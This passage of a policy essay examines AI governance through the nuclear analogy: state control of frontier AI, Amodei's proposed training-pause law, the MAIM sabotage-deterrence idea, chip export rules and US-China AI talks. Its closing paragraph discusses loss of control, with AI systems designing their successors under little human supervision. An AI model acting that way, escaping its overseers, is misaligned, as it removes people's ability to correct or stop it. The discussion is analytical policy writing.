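The economics writer Noah Smith agrees with Thompson and goes further. In Noahpinion, he argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because it cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private army can defeat it. Americans may own guns, he notes, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. If a few companies eventually control superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, their owners would be like warlords whom no government could resist. Smith therefore thinks it unreasonable to expect a state to leave frontier AI alone once the technology is close to becoming a weapon of mass destruction.

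Smith's second argument concerns customers instead of companies. He imagines a teenager who removes the safeguards from an AI agent and tells it to obtain a deadly virus. An ordinary chatbot might give the teenager information, but an agent could carry out much of the plan. Smith considers the objection that people can also commit mass murder with cars, which governments allow because the economy depends on them. AI agents could bring similar benefits, but when Smith wrote in March, he suspected that governments had not regulated them mainly because nobody had yet used one for something horrible.

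The car comparison supports more regulation than Smith's brief discussion suggests. Drivers need licences, cars have registration numbers, and manufacturers must meet safety standards, yet governments don't treat cars as weapons. A similar system could require developers to test agents, or to identify customers who ask for especially dangerous abilities, while still letting everyone else use the agents. It would work less well for open-weight models, since no company checks who runs them.

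Smith's remedies for these dangers also conflict. Putting the most capable models under state control might help against Eric, but if the danger is a small group with an obedient army of machines, state control could give that army to a president. A monopoly on force protects citizens only when institutions limit the people who exercise it. Smith says little about those limits, even though he dislikes the Trump administration's lawlessness.

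His argument is also stronger for letting the government prohibit things than for letting it command them. Fear of Eric is a good reason to let the state stop a company from making or selling something dangerous, as it does with tanks. But the Pentagon wanted a company to supply a service without conditions, and fear of Eric is not a good reason to let the state command that. A company could comply with every safety rule and still have good reasons not to help with surveillance.

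### One person's decision to release a model

The nuclear analogy can also support dividing power. Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, with the heads of leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, she writes, but each can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions. The harm would come through the actions of people who use the model. She thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one individual so much responsibility.

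The comparison is loose in some respects. A board, investors, employees and the law can constrain a company's chief executive, while no official can veto the president's launch order. A company that runs its model on its own computers can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall published weights. The case for a second decision-maker is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, which are as hard to reverse as a missile launch, although far less destructive at present.

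Some nuclear states require several officials to agree before using nuclear weapons, and an AI company could similarly need an outside evaluator's approval before a release. The evaluator would have an easier job than a nuclear adviser, because a release can usually wait a few weeks.

Gibbons also thinks people have not looked closely enough at two other parts of the analogy, nuclear safety and the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

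The Manhattan Project is an odd example to follow for anyone who wants more time. It was a secret wartime rush to build a single weapon, and the government owned the result. Today's AI companies sell their products to the public and pay for most of the work themselves. The safety comparison also has limits, because a warhead's sensors work the same way for any owner, while retraining often removes a model's safeguards.

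### A government power to block training

Amodei proposed a different role for the state in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law requiring leading AI companies to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

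This is a claim that AI requires a particular kind of authority, though Amodei does not use Winner's terms. The demand comes partly from the technology, because if models can do much of the work of building their successors, development could move faster than people can check it. It also comes from competition. Patel, who is sceptical of regulation, explains that safety research and slower development take money and time, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind. A rule that covers all the companies removes that disadvantage.

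This authority would govern the companies from outside, so it would be an external condition in Winner's sense. It would also be much looser than the authority over nuclear weapons, since the companies would still own their models and choose most of their own work. Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that for the most advanced systems the right comparison "may be closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation". A nuclear power company needs a licence and must accept inspectors, but the government does not tell it whom to supply with electricity. Thompson offers only a choice between submission and destruction, which leaves out this kind of arrangement.

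In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can therefore slow down voluntarily, but its delay does not bind other companies, and it may end the delay under financial pressure. Amodei's argument is good evidence that restraint needs some shared, enforceable rule, but it does not show that the president or a department must enforce it. Congress could, for example, give the job to an independent agency and require a judge to approve any long suspension.

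This choice matters because of Patel's main objection. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a president could use them against any company that resisted him. Officials might call a model dangerous because it criticised their tariffs, or because its developer had trained it to refuse to help with surveillance. The supply-chain dispute gives this objection some support, because the department used a law about sabotage against a supplier that had openly disagreed over its contract, and one court allowed this.

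But the government already has broad powers. Its June order took two models away from every customer within hours, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A well-written law might require more evidence and allow a quick appeal. Patel could answer that the law would add new powers to the ones officials already have, so it would protect companies only if it also limited the existing ones.

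David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's plan for a different reason. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to serve themselves. Anthropic can afford testing and legal compliance, but a new competitor may not be able to. Companies that helped write the test could also use a government evaluator's approval as a selling point.

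Ben Thompson had raised a similar suspicion in Stratechery, observing that Anthropic's safety policies often happen to suit its business. The company cited safety when it tried to limit Fable's help with building rival models, and again when it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. He thinks the company sincerely believes its reasons, which worries him more than cynicism would, because people who are sure of their good intentions may feel entitled to control everyone else.

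Amodei's defenders can reply that a waiting period would hurt the leading companies most, and that Anthropic has delayed its own work before any law required it. They can also point out that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Support from rivals shows that the idea does not favour Anthropic alone. But it is weak evidence that the idea is fair to smaller companies, since all four men run large AI developers that would benefit if new competitors found it harder to catch up.

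Even a self-interested company can propose a good rule. Sacks's charge is therefore a reason to examine who would write the tests, who would pay for them, and how capable a model would have to be before the law applied, rather than to reject the whole plan. If the law covered only the most expensive training runs, a start-up could grow for years before it needed an evaluator.

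## Whether AI creates its own form of deterrence

An American law could require American companies to wait before using a powerful model to build the next one, but it would not bind a laboratory in China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states would hold each other back by being ready to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

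### Sabotage in advance

If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. Other governments could not rely on its promises, and would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. But they could act before the project was finished, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can find and saboteurs can damage. A government that expects such sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

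Rivals could start by spying, then secretly degrade a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke them, to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to develop ways to verify what the computers are doing.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead could then grow quickly. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If automation made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of work at the old pace.

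A government that retaliates under MAD can no longer save its cities, but one that sabotages a rival's AI project under MAIM might still protect itself, because it acts before the project succeeds. This makes the threat of sabotage more believable in one respect, since the government would gain something by carrying it out. But it would have to act on a guess about what its rival would do, and the rival could retaliate.

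Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work. They find that MAIM lacks four and that the other three are uncertain. The table compares MAD and MAIM on the most relevant points.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What is under threat** | The rival's cities and people | The rival's AI project |
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, especially fully automated AI research |
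| **Can the other side see the trigger?** | Usually, since radar and satellites detect missiles, though false alarms happen | Partly. Data centres are visible, but the work inside them mostly isn't |
| **Do the means survive a first blow?** | Yes, if submarines and other hidden weapons survive | Unclear. Sabotage comes first, but a rival with much better AI might block it |
| **Does the damage last?** | Yes. The dead cannot be replaced | Perhaps not. Engineers can rebuild a data centre or restart training elsewhere |

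Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A government doesn't need to know who wrecked its data centre to learn that such projects are likely to fail. They are right, but the size of the loss still matters, because losing six months of work is much easier to accept than losing a city.

### When the prize outweighs the threat

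Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made a related objection. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a government loses about as much by halting its AI project as it would if rivals sabotaged the project. If so, the government may as well go ahead with it.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a government, that losing its project to sabotage costs it 10, and that a halt on both sides is worth 0. If rivals would succeed in stopping the project with probability s, the government can expect from racing:

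100(1 − s) − 10s = 100 − 110s

This is negative only if s is above about 91 per cent. In the earlier nuclear example, where an attacker stood to gain 10 and lose 100, a 9 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a threat to a project has to be far more reliable than a threat to a population. If sabotage also led to a war that raised the total cost to 100, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Escalation, which critics treat as a flaw in MAIM, would therefore also provide much of its deterrent effect.

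*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations formally. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is larger than:

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. The more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize must be for a state to strike. If π is 0.1 and I is 1, the prize must exceed 910 when D is 100, and 1,810 when D is 200.

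The model's race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, has no such restraint. Waiting doesn't protect either side, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe anyway, and whoever finishes first dominates the other completely. If that last assumption holds, which is disputable, fear of disaster doesn't slow either side, and the one that is behind needs some way to stop the leader, which MAIM would provide if sabotage worked.

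Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that AI would create its own form of deterrence. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to resist hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

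Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. Security at most laboratories is lax, the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and a state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind. They also say MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to continue, because the threat would push it towards slower and less risky methods. This is plausible, but it is weaker than the original claim that no power would dare to try.

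They compare sabotaging an AI project to the American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. The strikes show that sabotage can set a project back, but they are poor evidence that the threat of sabotage deters, since Iran kept enriching uranium for years while its enemies threatened to bomb it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

### Seeing a rival's progress

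A government can use MAIM only if it knows roughly how far its rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to a rival's progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts, and it is hard to watch many laboratories at different sites. Spying could make matters worse, because agents who learn how close a rival is to superintelligence may also steal what their own government needs to get there first.

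Even fairly good spies could raise many false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 1 in 50 chance of starting a fully automated project this year. Spies would notice a real project 90 per cent of the time, but would also report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none:

- correct alarms: 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018
- false alarms: 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098

About 84 per cent of the alarms would be false. A nuclear power with hidden submarines can wait after an alarm, but a government that relies on sabotage may feel that it can't, because its rival might soon be too strong to stop. This is why Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

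An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares this problem with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Paper filters on British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly. A state that built superintelligence would leave no such traces, and its own scientists might take time to agree that they had done it.

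Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but say the danger comes from the race and exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Nobody has observed one, so this disagreement is hard to settle, but MAIM looks much safer if the slower estimates are right.

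The trigger for an attack is also a matter of degree. Companies already use models to help build other models, and a country could automate a little more of the work each month without taking a step that obviously justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a laboratory could exceed a limit on automation without anyone outside knowing.

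Experts also disagree about whether slow progress would be reassuring. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. Sarah Kreps, in a paper summarised in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks a long period of ambiguity is the main danger because it gives governments more time to misjudge each other. Both could be right if the steps are small but governments cannot tell how small they are.

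Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience over trying to win or slow the race. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only if projects stay vulnerable to attack. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article says that states might have to agree to keep their computers in a few large sites even after the technology no longer requires it.

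The superpowers did something similar in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and so kept themselves vulnerable. But they were protecting an existing balance, and it is harder to persuade a government to leave its most valuable industry open to attack for the sake of an untested one.

### Chips, data centres and models

A treaty might reduce the need for sabotage if inspectors could control some ingredient of AI as they control enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips this way. Vaynman and Volpe's two tests, distinguishability and integration, suggest how hard this would be. The scores below are rough judgments for AI's three main ingredients.

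| | How easily can observers tell military from civil use? | How widely has it spread through the economy and armed forces? | Main difference from fissile material |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | Not easily. The same chip can serve a hospital or a cyberattack | Widely, although the best ones are mostly in large data centres | Users can reuse them, and can do so from another country |
| **Data centres** | The building is easy to find, but its purpose is not | Widely. One site may serve thousands of customers | Inspectors could see many unrelated secrets |
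| **Trained models** | Hardly at all. The same file can do both kinds of work | Very widely | Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall a published one |

All three are in the group where agreements almost always fail, by Vaynman and Volpe's count. Chips are the most like uranium, because few companies can make the best ones and inspectors could count them. A model is the least like uranium, because a company that hands one over may have kept a copy.

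The scores could change. Military missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets when governments put them in silos, and Wildeford and Delaney note that states could agree to make AI development infrastructure more specialised. If companies trained their largest models only at dedicated sites, inspectors could visit those sites without examining the computers that run banks and hospitals. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest using devices or software to verify where chips are. Such measures would make an agreement easier, but a government would accept the burden only if it already wanted one.

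### The chip rule of November 2026

So far the United States has relied on withholding chips, without a treaty. Withholding chips leaves a gap that uranium controls do not have, because a Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one over the internet. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, which it described as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits (BIS, 2026).

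Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

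Officials therefore look first at where the customer is headquartered, not at what it is computing. This makes sense if they cannot tell a harmless calculation from a dangerous one, but it means that a Chinese company making medicines may face the same restriction as one developing weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a country can keep a civil enrichment plant if it lets inspectors in.

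American policy had moved in the other direction in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls are effective for now, but they will become much less effective if China catches up in making chips.

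Withholding chips may also undermine MAIM. Mutual deterrence requires each side to have a project it would hate to lose, and a country without enough chips has less to lose if both sides start wrecking data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they gave up hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their models. The danger is smaller with China, whose programme is much stronger, but a policy meant to keep China behind makes it harder to reassure its leaders that nobody will use the lead against them.

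### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In June the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) called for such an agreement as the basis of a new détente and compared the present with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After a three-day summit in Washington that month, they agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working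 groups.

Such a channel would be useful even to governments that never agreed to limit anything. If a Chinese training run failed mysteriously, American officials could at least deny responsibility before anyone retaliated. The Cold War offers some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

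The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The narrower version could leave a drone free to choose a single target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

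This promise is more like the taboo on using nuclear weapons than the control of fissile material. It limits what armies do with AI but not how much of it either country builds, so neither gives up much. It is also almost impossible to check from outside, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Both governments may still keep it, since neither has an obvious interest in letting software start a war. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

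### AI itself, or uses and beliefs

Nuclear deterrence begins with a harm that everyone can picture, but people disagree about what harm AI would do. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that harm from AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any explosion. According to the essay, AI-made disinformation and fake media similarly weaken trust in ways that are uncertain and hard to trace.

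If this is right, deterrence has a limited role, because there may be no attacker to threaten. Governments would still have reason for restraint because the damage could reach the country that caused it. But the essay's examples come from AI that was already in use, so they offer little evidence about whether a much more capable system could give one country military dominance. The Modern War Institute essay takes that possibility seriously but warns, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that AI may take years to spread. AI may never have an event like Hiroshima, which changed what governments believed within days.

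The same technology can also support opposite kinds of deterrence. Under MAIM, the threat of attacks on data centres keeps the peace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes MAIM alongside an earlier proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues, in which states would instead threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure. The properties of chips and models don't determine which arrangement states will adopt.

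Whether AI creates its own form of deterrence may depend on what leaders believe it can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that fear of a decisive American advantage could tempt adversaries into preventive conflict, even though nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Mazarr thinks that so far neither Washington nor Beijing sees the race this way, and that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition. But leaders who are unsure what AI can do could be persuaded to panic or to stay calm. A retired American general told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers were torn between hearing that AI would end the human race and hearing that it could not add four-digit numbers.

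Particular uses of AI have more definite strategic consequences. A system that could find every submarine would threaten a rival's ability to launch a second strike, whatever its owner intended, and fully automated research might turn a short lead into a very long one. Ordinary uses, such as translating documents or writing software for a bank, create no comparable reason to attack. The strategic effects of some uses are therefore not properties of AI in general, although the same model might be capable of both kinds of use.

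Losing control of an AI system is the danger that depends least on who owns it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies would have good reason to worry if a state let AI systems design their successors with little supervision. Americans trust the people who command British nuclear weapons, so they do not fear those weapons, but that trust would not protect Americans from a British AI system that nobody commanded. The danger still depends partly on how people run the project. A government that kept its researchers in charge of each step, and let outsiders confirm it, would give allies and rivals less reason to interfere.
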